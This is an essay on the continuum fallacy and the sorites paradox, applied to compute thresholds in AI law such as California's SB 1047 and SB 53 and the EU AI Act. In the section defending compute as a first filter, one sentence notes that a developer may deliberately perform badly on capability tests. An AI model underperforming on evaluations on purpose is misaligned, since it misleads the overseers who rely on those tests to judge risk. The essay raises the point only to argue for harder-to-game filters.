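# The continuum fallacy in arguments against drawing lines on AI capabilities

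## What the continuum fallacy is, and the opposite error

The continuum fallacy is the mistake of concluding from the lack of a sharp boundary between two things that they do not really differ, or that nobody can justify drawing a line between them. Logic textbooks also call it the argument of the beard. People commit it about many things that vary gradually, such as age, income and exam marks. Arguments about artificial intelligence are prone to it too, because the abilities of AI systems come in degrees, while a law or company policy has to apply to some systems and not to others. The opposite error is to choose a line for convenience and then treat it as marking a real difference in kind at exactly that point.

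Thouless (1930), in *Straight and Crooked Thinking*, used the example of a beard, which was already very old. A questioner asks whether a man with one hair on his chin has a beard, and the answer is plainly no. The answer is still no for two hairs, and for three. The questioner keeps adding one hair, and the other person never finds a comfortable place to say yes. Someone who says no at twenty-nine hairs and yes at thirty seems to believe that a single hair makes the difference between a bare chin and a beard, yet a man who keeps gaining hairs does eventually have a beard.

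Thouless thought that no reasonable person would fall for this about beards, but that people readily do when their emotions are involved. In his example, opponents of the distinction between proletarians and capitalists would ask exactly when a man becomes a capitalist, and whether a worker with £25 in the bank is one. Thouless replied that wealth does vary continuously, but that the difference between owning capital and not owning it is still among the most important external differences between people. He called it "equally wrong" to believe in a sharp dividing line between the classes and to believe that they do not differ.

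An economist could still object to the two terms, for example by arguing that ownership explains less about how people live than Thouless supposed. That objection would need evidence, which the question about £25 doesn't provide.

Thouless showed how bad the inference is with a simpler example. A printer orders white paper, but the manufacturer sends black. When he complains, the manufacturer answers that no paper is perfectly white, that the paper it sent is not perfectly black, and that nobody can say exactly where white stops. All three statements are true, but the printer still returns the paper because it is clearly not white.

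### The sorites paradox

Behind the fallacy stands a much older puzzle, which philosophers usually credit to Eubulides, a Greek of the fourth century BC. It takes its name, the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and a single extra grain never turns something that is not a heap into one, so a million grains are not a heap. The general form has two premises and a conclusion:

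- F(0).
- For every n, if F(n), then F(n + 1).
- Therefore F(N), however large N may be.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* illustrates this with childhood. A newborn is a child, and someone who is a child today will still be a child tomorrow. Applying the second premise day after day leads to the conclusion that a person 36,500 days old, or about a hundred years old, is a child.

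The conclusion is absurd, the first premise is plainly true and the reasoning is ordinary mathematical induction, so we have to reject the second premise. The logician George Boolos pointed out that this premise is also ridiculous in its own right, since it implies that if a one-day-old is a child then so is a centenarian. But under classical logic, rejecting it means accepting that for some number n, a person is a child at n days old and no longer a child the day after, and hardly anyone believes that there is such a day.

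"Child", "heap" and "beard" are vague words, meaning that in borderline cases it is unclear whether they apply. Vagueness alone does not produce the paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), it also needs an ordered series of cases, neighbours that differ very slightly or not noticeably at all, and a word that is true of the first case and false of the last. Without the last condition the result would not be paradoxical, so anyone who infers from the paradox that its two ends are alike is rejecting a fact it depends on.

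The continuum fallacy is different from the sorites paradox. In *The Argument of the Beard*, Walton (1996) distinguishes a paradox, in which premises that seem true lead by steps that seem valid to a falsehood, from a fallacy, which is an error or deceptive tactic that often fools people. People who study the sorites reject the conclusion that centenarians are children and try to find the step that failed, whereas someone who commits the fallacy wants the audience to accept the conclusion. The inference "there is no sharp line between A and B, so A and B do not differ" is plainly bad, whatever the correct solution to the paradox, because black paper differs from white paper even though there is no sharp line between them.

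That solution remains in dispute. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, lists three of the most popular theories.

Epistemicists hold that a vague word has a sharp boundary, but that we cannot find out where it is. On their view, one particular day is the last day of childhood, so the second premise is false.

Supervaluationists count a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise, and as neither true nor false if it is true on some and false on others. Every acceptable way of making "child" precise gives childhood a last day, so it is true that childhood has a last day, although it is not true of any particular day that it is the last.

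Degree theorists allow sentences to be true to any degree between 0 and 1, so "she is a child" becomes very slightly less true each day. On a common version of the view, each step in the argument is almost completely true, but the small shortfalls add up to a large error.

On all three accounts the newborn is a child and the centenarian is not, though the accounts differ about the middle of the series. The epistemicist puts the two on opposite sides of a hidden boundary. The supervaluationist holds that every acceptable way of making "child" precise includes the newborn and excludes the centenarian. The degree theorist gives the newborn the value 1 and the centenarian the value 0.

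A few philosophers accept the paradox's conclusion. Unger and Wheeler both concluded in 1979 that words such as "heap" and "bald" apply to nothing. Even this view gives little support to someone who wants to say that the ends are the same, because one grain and a million grains would still differ by 999,999 grains, even if neither could be called a heap. Its supporters also have to be selective about which of these arguments they accept, because the same reasoning works backwards. If a million grains make a heap and taking one away never matters, then a single grain is a heap. Accepting both arguments would mean that all collections are heaps and that none are.

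The reasoning is appealing because each step seems negligible, even when the steps together make a large difference. Suppose an activity carries some risk, and 200 successive changes each raise that risk by 3%. Few people would worry about any one change, but together they multiply the risk by 1.03²⁰⁰, or about 370. If the risk began at one in 100,000, it is now about one in 270.

Now suppose that somebody decides to count only a doubling of the risk as a difference that matters. No single step matters by that standard, and no run of 23 steps does either, since 1.03²³ is about 1.97. A run of 24 steps does. With a stricter or a looser standard the number of steps would change, but some number would always be enough. "Too small to matter" is true of each step and false of the sum. Monroe Beardsley's textbook of 1966, which Walton quotes, reduces the mistake to one bad inference: a large difference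 of degree consists of many small ones, and is therefore not large. (Nothing in the calculation picks out one step as the right place for a line. That is a separate question, and a harder one.)

A case may also be unclear only because nobody has looked hard enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness describes a mother who cannot tell by looking at her son whether he is obese, but who might settle the matter by calculating his body mass index. He is a borderline case in the deeper sense only if no possible inquiry could decide the question. People can be too quick to conclude that none could. A snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, for example, though the question of where it begins can sound unanswerable. So when somebody calls a threshold vague, the word itself may be vague, or the uncertainty may come from inadequate tests that could be improved.

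The grey zone of unclear cases has unclear edges of its own. Twilight lies between day and night, but we are as unsure when twilight starts as we are when day ends. There may be good practical reasons to add a middle category between "safe" and "dangerous", but whoever adds it still has to decide what belongs in it.

### Attacked as vague, then as arbitrary

Walton studied the argument of the beard as a move people make against each other in argument. He searched, by his estimate, more than two hundred logic textbooks and found the argument under that name in nine, which did not agree about what it was. His own analysis starts with ordinary classification. Someone says that a five per cent return is mediocre, that government bonds pay five per cent this year, and that they therefore earn a mediocre return. An opponent who dislikes the conclusion can attack the criterion in two ways.

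One is the argument from vagueness: we should reject a classification if its criterion is too vague to give the precision that the classification requires. How much precision it requires depends on how it will be used. "Mediocre" is precise enough for two friends talking about their savings, but not for a contract that obliges a fund manager to sell every mediocre holding, because the manager and the client could disagree in good faith about half the portfolio.

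The other is the argument from arbitrariness, that we should reject a classification because its criterion is arbitrary. Walton holds that the person under attack is entitled to ask two critical questions: whether the criterion is really arbitrary and, if it is, whether that is a sufficient reason to reject it.

An arbitrary limit is often still reasonable. Walton takes an example from W. Ward Fearnside's 1980 textbook, in which a student cannot enrol in a class because the limit is 60, and complains that one more student would not matter and that 60 is an arbitrary number. If the room has 60 seats, the number is not arbitrary and the complaint is mistaken. Otherwise, the student may well be right that 61 would have served equally well, but it does not follow that the limit is unreasonable. Fearnside observed that we start school, marry, vote and draw a pension at ages that somebody had to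 pick, and that these lines are arbitrary in the sense of being matters of convenience, which does not make them unfair.

Calling a line "arbitrary" can mean very different things. The charge is harmless if it means only that the line could have been drawn slightly elsewhere with equal reason, as with a limit of 60 in a class that works best with about 60 students. It is far more serious if no one can explain the number, as with a limit of 60 in a hall that seats 300, because the limit might as well have been 20 or 200. Critics of a threshold often show that it could move a little and then write as though they had shown that it could be anywhere.

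The objections are most effective when combined. Walton describes how people arguing in ordinary language constantly move between vagueness and precision. Somebody proposes a rule that uses an ordinary word, and an opponent objects that the word is vague, so the proposer replaces it with a number. The opponent then describes a case just on the other side of the number, asks what the difference could be, and calls the number arbitrary. If the proposer goes back to the word, the opponent can repeat the original objection.

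Any criterion for dividing a continuum is either vague or precise, and any precise one could be moved slightly. An opponent who accepts neither kind has ruled out every possible criterion, including those behind speed limits and pass marks. Because the objection applies equally to every line, it is no evidence against the one being proposed.

Not every critic who raises both complaints is laying the trap. A lawyer might reasonably think that a statute's wording is too vague to justify sending anyone to prison, and also that the number in the latest draft measures the wrong thing. A critic who can't describe any acceptable criterion, at any level of precision, is laying the trap. Walton thinks it can be quite reasonable for the proposer to admit that a criterion is vague and keep it, or to make it precise, admit that the exact figure is arbitrary and defend it anyway.

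Walton suggested that these arguments go wrong when someone presses them so aggressively that the other side has no chance to ask the critical questions, but he did not offer a test for telling fair uses from fallacious ones. His suggestion works for conversations, but policy arguments mostly appear in print, where nobody can interrupt. For those, it is more useful to look at exactly what the writer infers from the missing boundary.

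The beard is also easy to confuse with the slippery slope, as several of the textbooks do. Someone using the beard compares two neighbouring cases on either side of a proposed line and denies that they differ. A slippery slope involves a series of cases, in which taking or conceding each step makes the next impossible to refuse.

### Four conclusions from a missing line

People who point out the lack of a sharp boundary draw at least four different conclusions from it, and often switch between them without noticing.

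The boldest claim is that **there is no difference**. Manicas and Kruger pointed out in a 1968 logic textbook that this would commit a person to saying that hot is the same as cold, and smart the same as stupid. Few people say this outright. They usually say that something is "only a matter of degree", which T. Edward Damer's 1980 textbook singles out as the everyday expression of the fallacy. The remark is often true, but "only" wrongly implies that the difference is unimportant. The difference between a risk of one in 100,000 and a risk of one in 270 is also a matter of degree. Thouless's remedy was to reply that the difference is real all the same, and that the same reasoning would abolish the difference between black and white.

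Others conclude that **the term is meaningless**, but nearly every word outside logic and mathematics is vague, and we use these words successfully. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, did regard vague predicates as incoherent and wanted an ideal language without them. But many philosophers think that "vague" is itself vague, which would make the word Frege needed to state his complaint incoherent too. A better objection is that people sometimes use a term without a definite or consistent meaning. Thouless devoted a chapter to words used with only a general drift and to words that change their meaning partway through an argument, such as "crowd" when a writer applies it first to a mob in the street and then to a whole electorate. If two people disagree about the clear cases of a term as well as the borderline ones, they do not share a meaning. Asking for examples will usually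 expose this better than asking for a definition, since a term can have good examples on both sides and no exact definition.

A third conclusion is that **any line is unjustified**. An essay in the New Statesman attacks the idea of a poverty line on these grounds, as "a gratuitously manufactured discontinuity in a continuous reality". The essay accepts that poverty is real and says that it matters very much if children starve. Its objection is that weekly income is continuous, so sorting everyone into two groups discards most of what we know about them. This argument is fairly strong as advice to statisticians. Thouless similarly recommended describing paper by the percentage of light it reflects instead of calling it white or grey.

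The advice does not apply to every use of a line. A government that pays a fixed benefit to poor households has to decide for each household whether to pay. It could taper the benefit as income rises, but it would still have to choose where the taper starts and ends. We judge stipulated cut-offs like these by standards other than truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness lists simplicity, respect for existing usage, and fruitfulness. Some lines meet these standards much better than others, and none has to fall at a natural break.

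Finally, some people conclude from the lack of a sharp boundary that **regulation is pointless**. They may be right in a particular case, because the rule may cost more than the harm it prevents, be easy to evade, or need revising faster than officials can manage as the technology changes. But a critic would have to support each of these claims with evidence about how the rule would work, and the lack of a sharp boundary isn't such evidence. If no line between the harmless and the dangerous is defensible, someone could conclude that the state should regulate everything as easily as that it should regulate nothing, just as the sorites can be used to prove that every collection of grains is a heap or that there are no heaps.

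### Treating a chosen line as a natural one

Thouless gave equal space to the opposite error. Suppose we call paper white if it reflects more than 80% of the light that hits it, and grey or black if it reflects less. One sheet reflects 79%, another 81% and a third 95%. Our rule classes the first sheet as grey and the other two as white, although the first two differ by only two percentage points and the two white sheets differ by fourteen. The rule is fine as long as we remember that we made it. The error is to reason from the label and expect the 81% sheet to behave like the 95% sheet and unlike the 79% sheet.

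Thouless saw the same thing in the way people were classified. Intelligence tests showed scores at every level, with no gaps, but the vocabulary of the time sorted children into "backward", "normal" and "bright". He accepted that such divisions could be convenient in practice, but considered it crooked thinking for a teacher to believe that the children were as sharply divided as the words.

Textbooks often call this the black-or-white fallacy, but they use the label inconsistently. Beardsley's book and one other use it for something much closer to the argument of the beard. Other textbooks use it for the failure to admit any middle ground between extremes or, in Henry Byerly's 1973 textbook, for thinking in which people draw boundaries "too sharply and simply".

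Walton thinks the category could usefully cover one kind of bad reply, though he would prefer another name for it. He illustrates the reply with two imaginary people, Bruce and Wilma, who are arguing about abortion. Bruce holds that the fetus is a person from the start of the third trimester. Wilma answers that nothing important changes between the day before and the day after. Bruce could say that everyone has to draw the line somewhere, and that he draws it there because doctors sometimes have to treat the fetus as a patient in that period. He would then be defending a line he chose, and Wilma could question his reasons. In another version, Bruce claims to have discovered the line. He insists that the concept of a person is not vague at all, that the fetus becomes a person on the first day of the third trimester, and that no rational thinker could disagree.

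Some lines really are discovered. Philosophers call a grouping a natural kind if it reflects how the world is divided, independently of the purposes of those who classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) contrasts the metal zinc, which is a natural grouping, with cars manufactured in Germany, a grouping that is far from random but reflects human interests. One common test, which not all philosophers accept, is that there can be no smooth passage from one natural kind to another, because we would then have to draw the border ourselves. Chlorine and argon pass this test because a chlorine atom has seventeen protons, an argon atom has eighteen, and no atom can have seventeen and a half. Bruce would have been right to hold his position if he had been talking about chlorine.

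The opposite error is to treat a line like the one around German cars as if it were like the one around chlorine. There is nothing wrong with the category of German cars, since customs officers and spare-parts dealers find it useful and there are plain facts about which cars belong in it.

A smooth rise in one quantity can also go with a jump in another. Thouless mentions the man who loaded his camel one straw at a time, sure that a single straw could never hurt it, and who blamed the last straw when the animal's back broke. The injury was sudden even though the load grew by tiny amounts, so showing that the straws are all alike does not show that nothing happens suddenly. The sudden break also does not mean that the final straw was special, since a stronger camel would have carried it.

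### Three questions for any line

Three questions help to show whether someone attacking or defending a line has made either error. The minimum age for a driving licence is a good example to try them on, because people clearly chose it.

*Do the clear cases at each end differ?* A six-year-old and a thirty-year-old differ greatly in their ability to drive, and the awkward cases in between don't change that. If they didn't differ, the objection to the age limit would be correct, but for a reason unrelated to vagueness. The difference must also be relevant to the rule's purpose, so a difference in height wouldn't justify the limit.

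*Does the proposed line track that difference?* Age is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for the driver's judgement and skill. Some people of fifteen would drive well and some people of forty drive badly. The limit is defensible if drivers above it are on the whole considerably safer than those below it would be, and if no better measure is practical. Many of the strongest objections to real thresholds are that they track the relevant difference poorly. An AI law that covers only models trained with more than a stated amount of computing also relies on a proxy, and a critic who shows that the proxy no longer tracks the danger makes a serious point without committing any fallacy. Asking this question also helps people avoid the opposite error, because even when a line tracks a difference well on average, they can infer very little from it about how two cases close to it differ.

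How precise a line needs to be depends on its use. A licensing office must say yes or no to every applicant and treat applicants alike, so it needs an exact minimum age, even though no one becomes a better driver overnight. A parent deciding whether to lend a teenager the car can work with "old enough to be sensible" and would gain nothing from a number. So the complaint that a term is too vague is incomplete unless the critic says what it is too vague for. A rule that threatens people with prison has to let them know in advance whether they are breaking it, but a rule that only prompts an inspector to take a closer look can tolerate a wide grey zone, because the inspector can then examine the unclear cases.

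## Compute thresholds in California and EU law: is the number arbitrary?

Several laws impose extra duties on developers who use more than a stated amount of computing to train an AI model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. The European Union sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and American lawmakers have mostly set theirs at 10²⁶. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an Nvidia A100, a chip many developers have used for training, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so ten thousand of them would take about a year to perform 10²⁶.

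The American figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the order defined the models it covered in two ways. One definition described them in words as models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons. The other was a placeholder for use until the Department of Commerce had worked out technical criteria. Under it, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (or 10²³, if the training data was mainly biological sequences). They had to tell the government about planned training runs, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. President Trump revoked the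 order in January 2025, but California's legislature had already borrowed the number.

The version of California's SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered any model whose developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as one trained with that much computing in 2024, which would have included capable models trained with less. The final version dropped the performance test and covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, so models above the compute threshold would have been exempt once they became cheap enough to train. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold.

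According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the bill would have required developers of covered models to submit plans for reducing the risk of "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and to take reasonable care to prevent them.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His argument, in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), runs roughly as follows:

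1. The bill applies only to the largest and most expensive models.
2. Smaller, specialised models may turn out to be as dangerous as these, or more dangerous.
3. The bill could therefore give the public a false sense of security.
4. It ignores how people use a system: whether they deploy it in a high-risk environment, let it make critical decisions or give it sensitive data.
5. It would therefore impose strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, and might hold back useful innovation.
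6. Rules for this technology must keep pace with it and rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems are heading, which these do not.
7. So the bill is not the best way to protect the public.

Newsom objected that size and cost are the wrong things to measure, because thresholds based on them miss dangerous models and catch harmless uses. This is a proxy objection, and it does not commit the continuum fallacy because none of its premises is about a blurred boundary. Newsom did not call 10²⁶ vague or ask what difference one more operation could make. He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted".

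The argument is still weaker than it looks. The second premise is only about what "may" happen, and Newsom gave no example of a small model as dangerous as the large ones. Even if he was right, that would be a reason to add the dangerous small models to the law, not to leave out the large ones. He wanted the state to look at a system's actual risks regardless of its size, but somebody would first have to choose which of many thousands of systems to examine. How people use a system matters a great deal for discrimination or privacy, but less for the catastrophes that SB 1047 was about, some of which could begin before anyone had deployed the model.

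The strictness of the standards is also open to dispute. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the safeguards mostly meant having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

The third premise is a prediction that the public would make the opposite error and assume that models below the line are safe. People could easily make this mistake, but a legislature can reduce the risk by how it writes the law.

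### Slightly different, or ten times different

A threshold of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would have served as well as 10²⁶. Objecting to 10²⁶ on that ground is what Walton called the argument from arbitrariness. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) compared this objection to complaining that a speed limit is 65 miles per hour instead of 66. They work at the Institute for Law & AI but were giving their own views. They conceded that there is "something inherently arbitrary" about the choice, but pointed out that governments set limits anyway in every other field.

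Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, if the threshold were 10% higher, the largest run would cross it about 25 days later. Models this close in training compute carry nearly the same risk, so a slightly misplaced threshold does little harm.

The American and European figures differ by a factor of ten, which would amount to about 20 months at the same rate. Hooker (2024) wrote in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that none of the policies had justified choosing its number over a smaller or larger one. This complaint is much more serious, because it suggests that almost any number might have been chosen.

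Heim and Koessler partly explain the choice of thresholds. In mid-2024, the most advanced models had used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. A government that wanted to examine the best existing models would choose 10²⁵, as the EU did. One that thought existing models were safe enough but worried about the next generation would choose 10²⁶. Ball and Ramakrishnan likewise report that most supporters of SB 1047 meant its threshold to cover the models that would follow GPT-4 and its rivals. There were therefore reasons for both numbers, at least to the nearest power of ten, but those reasons concerned the state of the industry at the time. Ball and Ramakrishnan found nothing in machine-learning research to suggest that models above 10²⁶ are especially likely to be capable of catastrophe.

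Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, makes the charge more bluntly in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, writing that there is "no strong technical basis" for the American or European definitions. Her first evidence is that no model on the market had passed the 10²⁶ threshold when the executive order introduced it. This is poor evidence, because a threshold meant for the next generation of models should have no existing models above it when it is introduced.

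Her better evidence is about what happened next. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model known to pass 10²⁶, and many more were likely to follow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated from trends in investment, hardware and the number of models companies release. It counted only notable models, such as highly cited or record-setting ones, and counted each large training run once, even if it produced several versions of a model.

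| Scenario | Notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

The projections vary widely, but even in the lowest, dozens of models exceed a threshold that lawmakers set to cover a handful. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

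Whether 235 models are too many depends on the purpose of the threshold. If regulators want to watch only the few most advanced models, they have to keep raising it. But if they want to find models that could help someone kill thousands of people, and models above 10²⁶ operations can do that, then the two-hundredth such model is as dangerous as the first, and it would be a mistake to exempt it because such models had become common. Better algorithms would then be a reason to lower the threshold, since they produce the same abilities with less computing. Heim and Koessler list considerations on both sides and say it is not obvious whether the threshold should go up or down.

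Maldonado cites both the rising count and the better algorithms. She can do this consistently because she wants a different measure, a definition that a federal agency would base on dangerous capabilities and update regularly. She is therefore not inferring from the lack of a natural break that no line is any good.

### Compute as a proxy for danger

Hooker's paper was an early, detailed argument that training compute is a poor measure of danger. She collected cases in which small models outperformed much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), easily beat the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best small models rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

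These comparisons show less about compute than they seem to, because they are based on parameter counts, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a larger one trained on less. Hooker's explanation of why small models had improved is more important. Developers had learned to choose better training data, so they needed less of it. They used distillation, in which a large model produces examples that train a smaller one to behave like it. They also got better results from finished models by having them reason step by step, look things up, or produce several answers and pick the best. Hooker cites an estimate that some improvements of this last kind help as much as 5 to 20 times the original training compute would, yet they add little or nothing to the number that the law counts.

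She also pointed out that the policies left unclear whether to add up the training compute of several models working together in one system. The separate 10²³ line for biological models gave developers an incentive to keep biological data just below half of the total. Two models with the same training compute fall on the same side of the line even if only one has had safety training.

Events soon strengthened Hooker's case. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. o1 performs better when it has more time to think, which uses compute after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that a few months later OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding. They think neither small model probably passed 10²⁶. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the objection with the same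 main examples and adds that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute.

Hooker comes closest to the continuum fallacy when she discusses what would justify a threshold. She writes that the number would ideally reflect a scientific consensus about the scale at which particular risks emerge. She notes that one biological model had exceeded the 10²³ line about sixfold without seeming decidedly riskier than its predecessors, and doubts that the line marks an "inflection point". Her evidence is a good reason to doubt that danger jumps at 10²³. But someone who chose the line only to decide which companies must file a report can accept that evidence and keep the line, because that use doesn't depend on a jump.

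Hooker did not infer that all thresholds are unjustified, though. She recommended one that is reset every year to a percentile of the models released, along with an index built from several measures. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but the same share of models would be above the line every year, even if all of them were harmless or all were dangerous.

### The defence: compute as a first filter

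Heim and Koessler accept much of the objection. They say that more compute correlates with lower loss (a measure of the model's errors on its data), lower loss with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with greater risk. Because each of these correlations is imperfect, they call compute "a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy for risks". They disagree with Hooker about what a crude proxy is useful for.

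They argue that regulators should use a compute threshold only to decide which models deserve a closer look. Regulators can estimate a model's compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. Cloud companies can check the figure without learning how the model works. Using less compute to stay below the threshold will usually produce a worse model, whereas a developer may find it easy to do badly on a particular test on purpose. After this first step, capability tests should determine which safeguards a model needs, and developers should be able to drop any precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

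Heim and Koessler conclude from this that, in general, the cruder the proxy, the cheaper to meet and less final its requirements should be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which Koessler co-wrote, rules out using compute to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable.

Others defend the filter in similar terms. Arnold and Bernardo called compute an "excellent initial filter" that works best with capability tests. They warned that any fixed number would become obsolete and that regulators must be able to change it quickly. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) agrees that compute can be a poor proxy, but argues that it may be the only usable one until governments can evaluate models well themselves. It adds that merely requiring developers to register large models would cost very little.

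Compute thresholds depend on the correlation between training compute and capability, which reasoning models have not removed. Arnold and Bernardo, writing after the release of o1, observed that for any fixed amount of thinking time, a model with more training compute still tends to do better.

The filter defence works better for harmless models above the line than for dangerous ones below it. Developers of the harmless models do some extra paperwork and testing, and the tests should reveal the mistake. But dangerous models below the line, which can result from distillation or longer thinking time, never get the closer look that would expose them. A law that uses compute as its first filter therefore needs another way to reach these models.

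### How the EU's line works

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, as the AI Act Service Desk reproduces it, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which another article defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute is used as evidence of these capabilities, not to define the class. If a model's training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model has them.

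The provider must then notify the European Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will. Under Article 52, on the same site, the provider can use the notification to argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that this argument must be about the model's capabilities. If the Commission rejects the argument as insufficiently supported, the model stays in the class. The provider then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against attackers and report serious incidents.

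The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10²⁵, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. A small model distilled from a large one could therefore fall outside the presumption and still face the same duties, as the law firm Fenwick explains in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*.

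Finally, the European Commission may amend the threshold, and must when necessary, so that it reflects the state of the art. Its guidance, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), described 10²⁵ as the figure the Act lays down "initially".

A rebuttable presumption avoids the opposite error of assuming that a legal line marks a sudden real change. Some legal systems presume that a person who has been missing for seven years is dead, without implying that the person died on the last day of the seventh year. If the person comes home, the presumption no longer holds. The EU's line works in the same way. It determines who has to produce evidence, and either side can still show that a model, whether near the line or far from it, belongs in the other group.

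The arrangement depends on the Commission using its powers, and it has to notice a dangerous small model before it can designate one. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the official text of 27 July 2026, just after the EU had published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, a package of amendments to the Act. Because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models, a fixed threshold matches the definition less well as those models improve. Models that were at the frontier in 2023 are now far behind it, but the Act still presumes that they match it unless their providers prove otherwise.

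### A model just under the line

In its research on models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, was trained with just under that amount of compute, so the EU's presumption does not apply to it. An official who concluded from this that the model is safe, and that a rival trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is not, would be making the same mistake as someone who expects Thouless's 79% and 81% sheets of paper to behave differently.

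If later improvements helped Llama 3 70B as much as the estimate Hooker cites allows, it would perform like an unimproved model trained with roughly 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is well above the European threshold and possibly above the American one. The improvements might hardly change its official FLOP count.

The model is old by the standards of the field and may well be harmless, but evidence of that would have to come from testing it. Its position below the line means only that its provider does not automatically have to notify the Commission.

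### The state laws of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Newsom signed a narrower California law, SB 53, which uses the compute threshold from the bill he had vetoed. According to Maldonado, it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York's RAISE Act originally had a similar compute threshold, a minimum training cost of $100 million, and a provision covering distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 removed the cost minimum and the distillation provision and adopted California's wording. Illinois's SB 315, also from 2026, and a draft federal bill in the House of Representatives use the same definition.

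According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three state laws mainly require developers to be open about their models, publish safety frameworks and report incidents. These requirements are fairly light, and Heim and Koessler think a crude proxy can support requirements of that kind. The developer of a harmless model above 10²⁶ would have to do some paperwork. The same threshold would be much harder to defend if crossing it meant that a company could not release its model.

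The laws are weaker on models below the threshold. New York's provision on distilled models, which directly answered one of the main objections to using compute as a proxy, is no longer in the law. California requires its definition to be reassessed every year, but Maldonado contrasts this with the European Commission's power to change the EU figure itself.

Using the same number everywhere saves companies from having to work out whether a model counts as a frontier model in one state but not in the next. That is a good reason for Illinois to copy California, but it is not evidence that California's number was right, and a figure repeated in statute after statute can easily start to look like a scientific finding. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* more sensibly argues that finding the technically correct definition of a frontier model matters less than finding the policy that would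 catch the most worrying capabilities without hampering development.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose using a company's spending, rather than its models, as the trigger for regulation. In their sample text, the law would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It would cover everything risky that the company does, including how it guards its technical secrets and whether it checks its staff for saboteurs.

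They make a good case that this would spare regulators from deciding when a modified model counts as a new one, or whether a training run that failed halfway adds to the total compute. The law would also cover small models from large developers. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, would be covered however little compute its training used, because OpenAI spends far more than $1 billion a year.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal also needs a threshold, so every complaint about 10²⁶ applies to it in some form. For example, a company that spends $1.01 billion is no more dangerous than one that spends $990 million. They call the $1 billion figure illustrative and write that the use of a proxy "is, in itself, no objection". They argue that spending is a better proxy than compute, and that lawmakers would have to update it less often because companies change more slowly than models.

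That claim is doubtful for a fixed sum of money. Epoch AI found that the hardware cost of the largest training run had been roughly tripling each year. If a company's total spending grew that fast, it would rise from $100 million to $1 billion in about two years. The definition of which spending counts is also vaguer than a number of operations. It covers work on models that can perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks" and reason about as well as a typical human, and companies near the threshold would have a strong incentive to dispute which projects those are. They might also split themselves into smaller firms, although Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts have long experience with that tactic in banking and labour law.

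A few months earlier, Arnold and Bernardo had preferred compute to any threshold based on the developer, because it gave a clear, checkable measure that correlated with the risk. SB 53 sets thresholds for both compute and the developer's revenue. A new developer with rich investors and no customers could therefore train an enormous model and still avoid the strictest rules, whereas a threshold based on spending would cover it.

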